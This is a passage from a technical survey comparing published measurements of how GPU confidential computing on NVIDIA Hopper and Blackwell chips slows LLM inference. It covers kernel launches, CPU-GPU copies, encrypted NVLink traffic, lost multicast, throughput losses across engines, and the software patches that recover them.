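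A dishonest host could in principle send one tenant's data to a GPU outside the tenant's group. Because Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, that GPU should receive only ciphertext, so such misrouting is less serious than it would be under Hopper's Protected PCIe. This protection depends on each GPU agreeing on keys with the right partner, and Yin and Wang did not study how the GPUs authenticate one another. Misrouting can also stop the work altogether, which the threat model allows. Yin and Wang encountered an accidental case of this when outdated records in Fabric Manager caused memory errors inside a VM.

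Yin and Wang suggest signing the routes and moving Fabric Manager into a separate VM that tenants can attest. This would close the gap if the switches accepted routes only from that VM. Otherwise the host could reprogram the switches after the tenant's check. Tenants would also need reference values for the routes and a way to tell whether a signed set of routes is the one now in use.

Until then, a tenant can avoid the problem by renting a single GPU with NVLink turned off. Each B300 in the test had about 287 GB (267 GiB) of memory. The full 397 GB Qwen model does not fit, but the 199 GB compressed copy does, leaving about 88 GB for the KV cache and everything else. A tenant who needs the full model has to use at least two GPUs and trust the host's Fabric Manager. Renting all eight GPUs leaves none for other tenants, but the host still programs the switches.

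## Why confidential mode slows inference

Attestation usually happens once, before the first prompt, but encryption and isolation continue for as long as the model runs. Researchers measure how much these protections slow inference with microbenchmarks, small programs that time one operation repeatedly. A GPU in confidential mode computes at almost its normal speed. The delays arise when commands and data cross protected links between the CPU and the GPU or between GPUs. Researchers disagree about which crossings slow a language model most.

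### Arithmetic and GPU memory

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. On a B300, Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 by 8,192 matrices at 1,573.7 trillion operations per second with confidential mode off and 1,569.8 trillion with it on, about 0.2% slower. In another of their tests, a chain of 96,000 multiplications that the GPU could run without contacting the CPU took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, ran a range of benchmark programs on an H100 and found that the programs' GPU functions took 0.48% longer on average. These small slowdowns fit the hardware design, which leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted.

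One of Yin and Wang's results fits less well. A test that moved 1 GiB through the B300's memory ran 9% slower in confidential mode, at 2,879 GB/s instead of 3,156. If all memory access slowed that much, it would matter for decode, which spends much of its time reading weights from memory. But each pass of the test takes only about a third of a millisecond, so an extra 30 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second) to start the pass and wait for the result would be enough to explain the drop.

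Computation stays fast only if the data is already on the GPU. Some programs use unified virtual memory, which gives the CPU and GPU one set of addresses and moves data between them on demand. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this made GPU functions 5.3 times slower on average without confidential mode. With confidential mode on, they were 189 times slower, because each had to wait while the system encrypted, moved and decrypted the data. Inference servers normally avoid this by keeping the weights and the KV cache in GPU memory.

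Confidential mode can also slow arithmetic indirectly, by causing a GPU library to choose a slower version of a function. Many libraries time several versions and keep the fastest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that confidential mode disables the GPU's usual event timers because an attacker could use them as a side channel. A library that relies on those timers then bases its choice on meaningless measurements. According to NVIDIA, the FlashInfer library now reads a different clock on the GPU when confidential mode is on.

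### Kernel launches

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU, and is unrelated to the Linux kernel. The CPU starts each kernel by sending the GPU a command called a kernel launch. Generating a single token can take hundreds or thousands of launches.

Normally, the driver writes a kernel's arguments and settings directly where the GPU can read them. Gu and colleagues infer that in confidential mode the driver encrypts them and leaves them in the bounce buffer, and that a security engine such as SEC2 fetches, checks and decrypts them just before the kernel runs.

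Three groups have measured the slowdown. Khan and colleagues used a B200, a Blackwell GPU. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) compares the B300 with the H200, a Hopper GPU. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which runs all its models in TEEs.

| Test | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
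| One launch, B200 (Khan and colleagues) | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6× |
| One launch, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5× |
| Launch and wait for the result, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 14 µs | 55 µs | 3.9× |
| One launch, H200 (Verma and Drean) | | | about 2.0× |
| Average over benchmark programs, H100 (Yang and colleagues) | | | 1.42× |

The groups timed launches differently, so their figures are not directly comparable, but both Blackwell chips slowed down more than the Hopper chips. Verma and Drean found that the overhead on Blackwell doubled when they switched from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode. Hopper had no such jump. They could not explain the jump, but they found that most of the launch delay came from preparing for encryption rather than encryption itself.

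Yang and colleagues traced a kernel launch through the software on their H100 machine and found a similar cause. An ordinary launch went through about 37 layers of function calls, and a confidential one about 52. The extra calls allocated space for a bounce buffer, converted private memory to shared memory, and called Intel's TDX module to pass requests to the host. The worst slowdown, 5.31 times, was in a program with only ten launches. The first launch of a new kernel takes far longer than later ones, so a server that runs for days would rarely incur that delay. Yang and colleagues also ran the GPU in DevTools mode, and a production H100 may behave differently.

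The CPU can send commands ahead of time, so a slow launch delays the answer only when the GPU runs out of queued work. Suppose each launch takes 15 µs. If each kernel runs for 100 µs, the GPU always has the next one waiting. If each kernel runs for only 5 µs, the GPU sits idle for 10 µs before the next one arrives. Yang and colleagues found that slower launches added almost no time to programs with long kernels, but programs with many short kernels took noticeably longer.

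### CUDA graphs and the cost per submission

The CPU can avoid most launches by using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of kernel launches that it replays with a single command. Khan and colleagues tested this on an artificial decode step of about 180 launches. Confidential mode made the step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent every launch separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was recorded as one graph. In a smaller test, which ran eight kernels and chose the next token, a graph shortened the confidential step from 172.6 to 45.2 µs.

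They turned these results into a simple model. A submission is any command that the CPU sends separately, whether it launches one kernel or replays a graph:

added time per decode step = number of submissions × about 12 µs

On the B200, a launch takes 15.7 µs in confidential mode and 3.45 µs in ordinary mode, a difference of about 12 µs. The model therefore predicts an added 2.2 milliseconds per step for 180 separate launches and 12 µs for a single graph.

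Real inference engines fall somewhere in between. The widely used engine vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so it still makes about 185 submissions per step. Khan and colleagues ran the 9-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM with a batch of eight requests. The server produced 1,772 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on. Since each step produces eight tokens, one per request, the time per step is:

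- Confidential mode off: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms
- Confidential mode on: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms

The difference is 2.28 ms. At 12.25 µs per submission, that equals about 186 submissions, very close to the 185 that vLLM makes. The encryption library used only 0.5% of the CPU's time, so the cryptography itself was not the bottleneck.

If the model is right, confidential mode adds the same delay to each step, however many requests share that step. An extra 2.28 ms lengthens a 4.51 ms step by half but a 15 ms step by only 15%. This is the main reason confidential mode usually reduces throughput by a smaller percentage on a busy server than on a quiet one.

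### Copies between the CPU and the GPU

In confidential mode, data moves between the VM and the GPU at about a fifth of its normal speed. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55.5 to 11.3 GB/s for transfers to the GPU and from 57.4 to 12.1 GB/s for transfers from it. At these rates, restoring the 1 GiB KV cache of an 8,192-token text on Llama-3 8B would take about 95 ms instead of 19 ms.

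In confidential mode, the copy rate hardly depends on the GPU. It was about 11.6 GB/s on the RTX Pro 6000 and 10.0 GB/s on an H200. Faster GPUs therefore lose a larger share of their performance, because they compute faster but take about as long to copy data.

Programs normally speed up copying by using several CUDA streams, which are queues of commands that the GPU can process side by side. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode on the RTX Pro 6000, total throughput in their test stayed at about 5 GB/s however many streams they added. Adding contexts, which are separate GPU sessions with their own memory, raised the total from about 5 GB/s with one context to 35 GB/s with 24. Yin and Wang conclude that all the copies in one context share a small pool of secure channels and go through one after another. NVIDIA's operating guide mentions a limited number of such channels, but Yin and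 Wang inferred the queueing from timings and could not observe it directly.

Yang and colleagues instead attribute slow copying to software encryption. On their H100 machine, transfers peaked at 3.03 GB/s, just below the 3.36 GB/s at which one CPU core could encrypt data. Yin and Wang lost only 3.4% of the transfer rate when they disabled the CPU's widest encryption instructions, which suggests that encryption speed was not the limit on their system. Both explanations can be right because the systems differed. Yin and Wang used newer CPUs and a much newer driver, and a single context on their system moved data more than three times as fast as one of Yang and colleagues' cores could encrypt it.

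Programmers are usually advised to copy data to the GPU from pinned memory, which is normally the fastest option. Pinned memory is CPU memory that the operating system keeps in one place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly. Confidential mode rules out this direct access and can make pinned memory slower than ordinary memory. Verma and Drean found that on a B300, confidential mode reduced copy speeds from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s for pinned memory, but only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s for ordinary memory. On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that the two kinds of memory performed almost equally in confidential mode.

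Low bandwidth matters when a server loads weights or moves KV caches, but ordinary decode transfers very little data. For 128 simultaneous requests, the new token IDs from one step take up about 512 bytes, which would transfer in 0.05 µs at 11.3 GB/s. The fixed overhead of each copy is much larger. In Yin and Wang's test, copying 32 bytes from the GPU took 17 µs with confidential mode off and 40 µs with it on. Using 16 streams reduced the time per copy to 13 µs with confidential mode off, but only to 39 µs with it on.

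When a model runs across several servers, network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but Khan and colleagues report that confidential mode blocks this. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU, through a bounce buffer at each end. This makes it harder to run prefill on one server and decode on another, since that arrangement depends on moving KV caches quickly. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much this would slow inference.

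### When asynchronous copies block

At the end of each decode step, the CPU needs the tokens the GPU generated. In ordinary operation, it requests an asynchronous copy, which means it prepares the next step while the transfer finishes in the background.

In confidential mode, the copy goes through the bounce buffer. Yin and Wang found that the program waits for the whole transfer to finish, even if it requested an asynchronous copy. The request returns no error, so a developer may not notice. NVIDIA confirms that confidential mode can make many of these copies "effectively synchronous".

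Suppose a decode step takes 20 ms on the GPU and preparing the next one takes 3 ms on the CPU. If the two overlap, a new step starts every 20 ms. If the CPU can't begin preparing until the tokens have been copied to it, a transfer of only a few hundred bytes, a new step starts every 23 ms and the server loses about 13% of its throughput.

Khan and colleagues found signs of such waiting when they ran a small model on a B200 with 64 simultaneous requests. With confidential mode on, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power use fell from 687 to 543 watts. The drop in power use suggests that encryption was not making the GPU work harder. Engines can avoid much of this loss by having a separate thread wait for the copy.

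### Launches or small copies?

Khan and colleagues and Yin and Wang both used vLLM on a single Blackwell GPU, but they reached different conclusions about the main cause of the delay:

| | Khan and colleagues | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | B200 | B300 |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B |
| Simultaneous requests | 8 | 128 |
| Normal time per step | 4.51 ms | 21.5 ms |
| Added by confidential mode | 2.28 ms | 8.7 ms |
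| Cause they identify | About 185 submissions of 12 µs | Small copies that take 44 times as long |

Yin and Wang timed each operation and traced the delay to 1,138 copies in which vLLM allocated new CPU memory for a small table of positions and sent the table to the GPU. The average time per copy rose from 31.7 to 1,389 µs, which adds up to 1.54 seconds, almost all of the 1.56-second slowdown. vLLM made six of these copies per step, so the recording covered about 190 steps. The remaining slowdown, including any from launches, is less than 0.1 ms per step, whereas Khan and colleagues' model would predict 2.2 ms for 185 submissions.

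Another of their tests also provides evidence against launches as the cause of the slowdown. They had vLLM record each step as one complete graph instead of many pieces. If launches were the cause, this should have saved about 2 ms per step, but the server became slightly slower.

When Khan and colleagues turned CUDA graphs off, throughput fell to 246 tokens per second without confidential mode and 127 with it. If the batch size was still eight, confidential mode added about 30 ms per step, compared with 2.28 ms with graphs on. Small copies cannot explain this increase, because turning graphs off greatly increases the number of launches but should not change the number of position tables that vLLM copies. Verma and Drean also found that vLLM lost an extra 25 to 35 percentage points of decode performance without graphs. In Yin and Wang's setup, however, turning graphs off slowed the server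 equally in both modes.

Kernel length could explain the different results. If vLLM made 185 submissions in both setups, the GPU had an average of 24 µs of work per submission in Khan and colleagues' test and 116 µs in Yin and Wang's. A confidential launch takes about 16 µs on the B200 and 26 µs on the B300. The CPU can easily hide these launches if it has 116 µs to submit the next piece of work before the GPU finishes the current one. An average of 24 µs leaves little margin, and the GPU will sometimes have to wait because some submissions contain much less work than the average. Yang and colleagues' results on the H100 support this explanation.

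Even so, submissions may not account for the whole 2.28 ms in Khan and colleagues' test. Seven small copies, each with the 330 µs fixed overhead that Yin and Wang estimate, would add 2.31 ms, which fits the result just as well as 185 submissions. Khan and colleagues first attribute the roughly 50% slowdown to submissions, but later cite the same figure as typical of an engine whose blocking copies have not been fixed.

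Yin and Wang's explanation is also incomplete. The slow copies took 1,389 µs on average, about four times their estimated fixed cost of 330 µs, which Yin and Wang inferred from timings inside the VM without measuring the driver or the copy engines. A blocked copy may also spend much of its time waiting for other work to finish, and a profiler would count that time as part of the copy. Their own experiments suggest that waiting is the cause. Merging two of the copies into one saved only 1.0 ms per step, and reusing a permanent buffer saved nothing. A scheduling change that stopped transfers from competing with one another left a difference of just 0.36 ms.

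Khan and colleagues got almost the same result with another engine, SGLang, and a model whose design rules out overlapping steps. They recorded its decode steps as CUDA graphs, and confidential mode added 0.33, 0.35 and 0.36 ms per step with 16, 32 and 64 requests, respectively. They attribute this remaining delay to a setup time of about 11 µs, which is far too short to explain it. One crossing per step, at Yin and Wang's figure of 330 µs, would explain it, though the match may be a coincidence.

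NVIDIA says that slow work submission is "often the larger factor" in inference, but it also lists blocking copies among the problems engines need to fix. On present evidence, slow submission matters most for small models, small batches and servers that do not use CUDA graphs. For large batches with graphs turned on, blocking copies are the more likely cause of the slowdown. Repeating both sets of tests on one machine, with small and large batches, would show when blocking copies become the larger factor.

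### Exchanges between GPUs

When GPUs split each layer of a model between them, they usually combine their partial results with an all-reduce, which adds up the results from every GPU. In confidential mode, this step depends on NVLink because the alternatives are very slow. Yin and Wang measured about 10 MB/s over the fallback network connection, compared with 510 GB/s over NVLink.

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, and Khan and colleagues measured the effect on four B200s. Transfers by the copy engines lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth, and those by the GPU's computing units lost 18%. All-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%, although their table lists it as 10%. Short messages slowed much more, with the delay for a small write to another GPU rising from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

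They conclude that the cost of encrypted NVLink traffic is a hardware floor, which better software cannot remove. Verma and Drean's comparison with Hopper casts doubt on this, because Hopper's confidential mode leaves NVLink unencrypted:

| | Blackwell, encrypted NVLink | Hopper, unencrypted NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay per exchange, messages up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept in large transfers | 89% | 94% |

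Hopper does not encrypt the link, so link encryption cannot cause a delay there. Verma and Drean suspect that the GPU's secure firmware does extra bookkeeping each time it starts an exchange, but they cannot confirm this because the firmware is closed. Khan and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. Confidential mode adds similar delays to a short write (10.8 µs) and a kernel launch (12 µs), and both could come from the extra time needed to start an operation in that mode.

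Message size probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose two GPUs exchange data at 510 GB/s after confidential mode has reduced the bandwidth by 11%. A 1 MB message takes about 2 µs to send. The lower bandwidth accounts for only 0.2 µs of that, far less than the fixed delay of 10 to 15 µs. A 100 MB message takes 196 µs, and the lower bandwidth accounts for about 22 µs, more than the fixed delay. Messages are small in decode, which processes one token per request, and large in prefill. Khan and colleagues found most of their NVLink overhead in prefill, where bandwidth matters, while Verma and Drean concentrated on decode.

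Even for large messages, encryption may account for only part of the lost bandwidth. Blackwell loses 11%, but Hopper loses 6% without encrypting anything, so encryption might explain about 5 percentage points of Blackwell's loss. This estimate is rough because the two generations use different versions of NVLink. If firmware causes the fixed delay, "hardware floor" is too strong a term, since NVIDIA could reduce the delay with an update. Operators can reduce it only by making the GPUs exchange data fewer times, for example by splitting the model over fewer GPUs.

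Blackwell's confidential mode also cannot use multicast, a feature that lets the NVSwitch chips do part of an all-reduce. With multicast, each GPU sends its numbers to the switch once, and the switch adds them up and returns the total. In confidential mode, the switches cannot add the numbers because they receive only ciphertext, which is also why tenants no longer have to trust the switches with their data. Instead, the GPUs typically pass the data around a ring and do the additions themselves. With eight GPUs, each one then sends 2 × 7/8 = 1.75 times the size of the data.

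Some GPU functions will not run without multicast. For example, SGLang has a fast function that combines an all-reduce with the next operation in the model. In confidential mode, SGLang fell back to slower, separate steps until NVIDIA wrote a version of the function that uses ordinary GPU memory. Multicast matters less for models that send each token to a few specialized parts of the model on different GPUs, because those exchanges do not add up results from every GPU.

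Verma and Drean believe that Hopper keeps multicast because its design trusts the switches, and they give this as one reason Blackwell has the higher overhead. But NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* for driver version 580 list the functions that set up multicast as unsupported, next to several restrictions on Protected PCIe, Hopper's multi-GPU mode. If the restriction also applies to Hopper, losing multicast cannot explain the difference in overhead between the generations, and it might cause some of the delay that Verma and Drean attribute to Hopper's firmware.

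## How much throughput is lost on each chip generation

Published estimates of the throughput lost in confidential mode range from zero to more than 60%. Some of this variation reflects real differences in overhead, because a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a short decode step than of a long one. The rest comes from how each group measured the loss and which version of the inference engine it ran.

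### Measuring the loss

A fair test runs the same model and engine under the same load on the same machine, and changes only whether confidential mode is on. Khan and colleagues did this on a server with eight B200s. They used the same disks and GPUs for each pair of runs, and changed only the GPU's mode and whether Intel TDX protected the VM. Their results therefore show the combined overhead of the CPU and GPU protections, which is what a customer experiences.

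Tests on rented machines are less strict, because a difference between two machines could look like an effect of confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared a confidential type of H100 machine with an ordinary one in Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same class of hardware for both modes, but not necessarily the same machine.

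Studies also express the slowdown in different ways. If *x* is the throughput loss, then:

*x* = 1 − (tokens per second with confidential mode on ÷ tokens per second with it off)

increase in time per token = *x* ÷ (1 − *x*)

hardware needed for the same output = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

In Khan and colleagues' vLLM test with eight requests, throughput fell by 33%. The 50% they quote is the increase in time per token. An operator would need 1.5 times as many GPUs to maintain the same throughput. The increase in time can exceed 100%, although throughput can't fall by more than that. For example, if each token takes 118% longer, throughput falls by 54%.

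Wang and colleagues divide the difference in throughput by the throughput in confidential mode instead of the ordinary throughput. Their "gaps" of 17.7% and 21.1% are therefore throughput losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger percentages measure the extra hardware an operator would have to buy to make up the loss.

Throughput measures capacity only when the server has as much work as it can handle. The smallest loss Yin and Wang found, 1.1%, comes from a test that sent GPT-OSS-120B only 1.19 requests per second. The server could keep up with that load with confidential mode on or off, so the test doesn't measure how much confidential mode reduces capacity.

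All losses in the table below use the formula for *x*. "Requests" means simultaneous requests, and "in" and "out" are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the reply.

| GPUs | Model | Engine | Load | Loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1 × H100 | Mistral 7B | Not named | Overloaded | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
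| 1 × H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | Overloaded | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 × H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | Default scheduling | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 × H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM | 1–64 requests | 63–35% as published | Schambach and colleagues |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | SGLang, patched | 4–256 requests | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 1 × B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang, unpatched | 16–64 requests | 34–39% | Khan and colleagues |
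| 1 × B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched | 1–32 requests | Under 1% | Khan and colleagues |
| 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang, patched | 32 requests, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% | Khan and colleagues |
| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 | SGLang, patched | 32 requests, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 2.8–3.6% | Khan and colleagues |
| 1 × B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | 128 requests | 22–26% | Yin and Wang |
| 1 × B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM | 8 requests | 11–22% | Verma and Drean |
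| 8 × B300 | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM | 1–128 requests | 57–32% | Verma and Drean |

### Hopper

The first tests on Hopper suggested a small throughput loss. Phala measured a loss below 7% for typical requests in a 2024 benchmark, and Chrapek and colleagues found a similar loss a year later. Most tests since then have shown larger losses.

One reason may be that ordinary servers have become faster. vLLM's asynchronous scheduling prepares the next decode step before the results of the last one have reached the CPU. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that it raised ordinary throughput from 3,174 to 3,497 tokens per second but barely changed confidential throughput, which went from 3,133 to 3,106. The loss from confidential mode was therefore 1.3% with the feature off and 11.2% with it on.

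Wang and colleagues' main test overloaded the server by sending Mistral 7B ten requests per second. Each reply streamed at 28.5 tokens per second for about 35 seconds, for a total of about 1,000 tokens, so the server's overall output of 1,459 tokens per second was only about 1.5 finished replies per second. Most requests were waiting in a queue, so the first token took 280 seconds on average. Confidential mode lengthened that wait by 22%, but this is little help in predicting how quickly a normally loaded server would respond. The 15.0% throughput loss is more useful, because an overloaded server is working at full capacity.

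In a second test, with a fixed number of requests in progress, the throughput loss ranged from 10 to 17%. Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining throughput at 32 concurrent requests in confidential mode, but at about 40 on the ordinary server. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. An operator who sets the request limit from tests on an ordinary server could therefore overload a confidential one.

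Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more throughput than Mistral 7B in the overload test, despite having about four times as many weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity, but they caution that size may not be the cause. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion, fewer than Mistral uses, so a fixed delay can take up a larger share of its time. For models that use all their weights, Verma and Drean found the opposite pattern on one H200, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 8% and Llama 3.3 70B lost 1%.

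Schambach and colleagues published the largest slowdown on Hopper, a throughput difference of 62.8% for one request and 35.0% for 64. These figures do not fit their latency results, in which the delay between tokens rose by 35.2% with 64 requests, implying a throughput loss of about 26%. If they divided the difference by throughput in confidential mode, as Wang and colleagues did, the losses would be 39% for one request and 26% for 64.

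Those figures would still be high. The test used version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine. Verma and Drean tested version 1.3 on Blackwell and found a latency increase as low as 1%, which they credit partly to changes in how the engine copies data in confidential mode. The older version may have lacked those changes.

Verma and Drean recommend planning for a throughput loss of about 14% on a fully loaded Hopper server. This is close to Wang and colleagues' result and roughly twice what the early studies found.

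### Blackwell

NVIDIA advertises confidential inference on Blackwell at up to 98% of normal performance. In its tests of Qwen3.5-397B at seven load levels and two prompt lengths, only two of the 14 results showed a throughput loss of 2% or less. The average loss was 4.9% for 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% for 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA ran the non-confidential server used for comparison without SGLang's symmetric memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A customer who normally uses that option could lose more throughput than NVIDIA measured.

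Khan and colleagues got similar results with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. It lost 1.5% of its throughput on four B200s and about 3% on eight. These results come from an engine with NVIDIA's patches for confidential mode. On the standard version of SGLang, the small model Qwen3-8B lost 34 to 39% on a single GPU.

Other groups mostly tested vLLM without such patches. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured losses of 13 to 28% for four models in ordinary serving. In two further tests, meant to resemble real deployments, confidential mode slowed DeepSeek V4 Flash by a factor of 1.56 to 1.69 and GLM-4.7-Flash by a factor of 1.30 to 2.42, equivalent to losses of 36 to 41% and 23 to 59%. The range of 13 to 27% in the paper's summary therefore does not cover its worst cases.

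Verma and Drean report an even wider range. Confidential computing added as little as 1% to the time between tokens with TensorRT-LLM, but 118% with vLLM running Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs for a single user. For a fully loaded Blackwell server, they suggest planning for 25 to 30% overhead, about twice their figure for Hopper.

Yin and Wang's results for one model support this difference between generations. With vLLM's default scheduling, Qwen3.6-27B lost 11% of its throughput on an H200 (Hopper) and 22 to 26% on a B300 (Blackwell). That fits the finding that copies take about as long on a faster chip. The versions of vLLM may have differed, so the comparison is approximate. However, Blackwell with a patched engine loses less than Hopper with an unpatched one, so the engine can matter more than the chip generation.

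### The reported 61% loss

The worst figure for Blackwell is a 61% throughput loss on Qwen3.5-397B running on SGLang. An operator would need about 2.6 times as many GPUs to make up for it. The AI-generated gentic.news article *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* traces the number to a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda that the research firm SemiAnalysis later publicized. The article does not give the load, the number of GPUs or the software version.

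gentic.news blames the loss of multicast in NVLink's switches and concludes that no software patch could help. The multicast restriction is real, but the conclusion is wrong, since NVIDIA has patched SGLang to work around the restriction. With that patch included, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on the same model and engine. Khan and colleagues also ran the model on patched SGLang, using eight B200s, and found losses of 11.1% with 4,000-token prompts and 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts. Verda itself advertises confidential inference on B200s and B300s at "up to 99% of full speed".

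The improvement may be smaller than a drop from 61% to 7.5%, because the patch does not restore multicast. If Verda's ordinary server used multicast and NVIDIA's did not, the two companies measured the loss against different baselines.

### Batch size and reply length

On an unpatched inference engine, larger batches reduce the percentage loss, which is consistent with a fixed delay per step. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 in vLLM on eight B300s and found that confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 118% for one request with a short prompt, but by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts.

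Patched engines can show the opposite pattern, losing more throughput as the load rises. When Khan and colleagues tested MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, they found no measurable loss with one or eight requests, but a loss of about 5% with 64 or 128. In NVIDIA's results with 1,024-token prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% with four requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256. Khan and colleagues explain that the patches remove most of the fixed delay per step but not the time spent on encrypted exchanges between GPUs, which takes up a growing share of the total as the load rises.

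Reply length also matters. Khan and colleagues varied it while keeping 32 requests in progress, each with a 1,024-token prompt. Dividing the number of tokens in a reply by the server's total throughput gives the average server time per request:

| Reply length | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Added time | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 150 ms | 176 ms | 25 ms | 14.4% |
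| 512 tokens | 223 ms | 248 ms | 25 ms | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 401 ms | 432 ms | 30 ms | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 792 ms | 822 ms | 30 ms | 3.6% |

Confidential mode adds 25 to 30 ms per request, however long the reply is. This fixed delay supports Khan and colleagues' view that most of the remaining overhead occurs during prefill, which happens once per request. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers would therefore lose a larger share of its throughput than one that writes long reports.

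The effect of prompt length is less clear. On a single B300, Verma and Drean found that vLLM's throughput loss fell from 22% with short prompts and replies to 11% with long ones, which makes sense because the GPU had more work between crossings. On several GPUs, longer prompts also increase the data the GPUs must exchange. When Khan and colleagues split MiniMax-M2.7's attention layers over two GPUs, the added time per request rose from 23 ms with a 4,000-token prompt to 96 ms with a 32,000-token one. Yet a test with 32,000-token prompts on eight GPUs found no loss. Khan and colleagues conclude that long contexts add almost no overhead, but that test was a single run and does not fit their own explanation of the prefill overhead.

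### How the model runs

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several GPUs. With a wider split, each GPU does less arithmetic between data exchanges, so the fixed overhead of each exchange takes up a larger share of the time. When Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on B300s, the throughput loss with a single request was 41% on four GPUs and 54% on eight. With 128 requests, it was 27% on four and 32% on eight.

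Khan and colleagues found the same pattern at a much lower level, with four GPUs producing 94% as many tokens as eight. For that model, an operator with eight GPUs would do better to run two copies on four GPUs each. This would be true without confidential mode too, but confidential mode adds to the benefit. Training also depends heavily on exchanges between GPUs. On eight GPUs, Khan and colleagues measured losses of 10 to 19%, while Verma and Drean measured 18 to 32%.

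Another option is to give each GPU complete attention layers and spread only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over the GPUs. Khan and colleagues recommend this for long prompts because, as prompts got longer, the loss shrank for Qwen3.5-397B, which they ran this way, but increased for MiniMax-M2.7, which they ran with split attention layers. The two tests used different models and numbers of GPUs, so they do not isolate the effect of splitting the attention layers.

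Mixture-of-experts models also tend to lose more throughput than dense models, which use all their weights for every token. On one B300, Yin and Wang measured a loss of 14.2% for the dense Gemma 4 31B and 27.6% for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion weights per token. They attribute the gap to extra crossings between CPU and GPU when the model chooses experts. For this pair, however, the difference in normal time per token is enough to explain the gap. Confidential mode added about 70 microseconds of server time per output token to the dense model and 68 to the mixture-of-experts model. The latter normally needs less than half as much time per token, so nearly the same delay reduces its throughput by a larger percentage. For two Qwen models, the added time rose from 45 microseconds for the dense model to 62 for the mixture-of-experts model, so extra crossings may contribute there.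 These comparisons assume that both models in each pair ran under the same load.

Speculative decoding guesses several tokens ahead with a quick method, and the main model then checks them all in one pass. This can speed up replies but requires more communication between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. The worst slowdown in Yin and Wang's tests, a factor of 2.42, also came from speculative decoding with a single request.

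Speculative decoding may still be worth using in confidential mode. Suppose it makes an ordinary server twice as fast, and confidential mode adds 25% to the time per token without speculative decoding and 70% with it. Speculative decoding would then make the confidential server about 1.5 times as fast (2 × 1.25 ÷ 1.70).

### What the software fixes recover

NVIDIA's patches for SGLang and the FlashInfer library move the wait for each step's tokens to a separate thread, replace the disabled event timers, and extend CUDA graphs to prefill and mixed batches. Khan and colleagues tested these ideas together with the replacement for multicast. They state that the patches reduce a 35 to 39% loss to under 1% on the same workload, but the first figure comes from Qwen3-8B and the second from Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model's steps take much longer, so it would probably have lost less even without the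 patches.

Their decode timings are better evidence. In the unpatched test, Qwen3-8B took 8.28 ms per token with confidential mode on and 5.48 ms with it off. The patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms. If the patched timing is for the same model, the patches recovered nearly all of the loss, leaving a slowdown of about 3%.

On vLLM, Yin and Wang tried two fixes. The first is a setting that turns off asynchronous scheduling, and the second is a patch of about 30 lines that moves the wait to a separate thread. The table gives throughput in tokens per second on a B300:

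| Fix | Model and load | Ordinary server | Confidential, before | Confidential, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous scheduling off | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | 4,522 | 3,550 | 4,104 | 57% |
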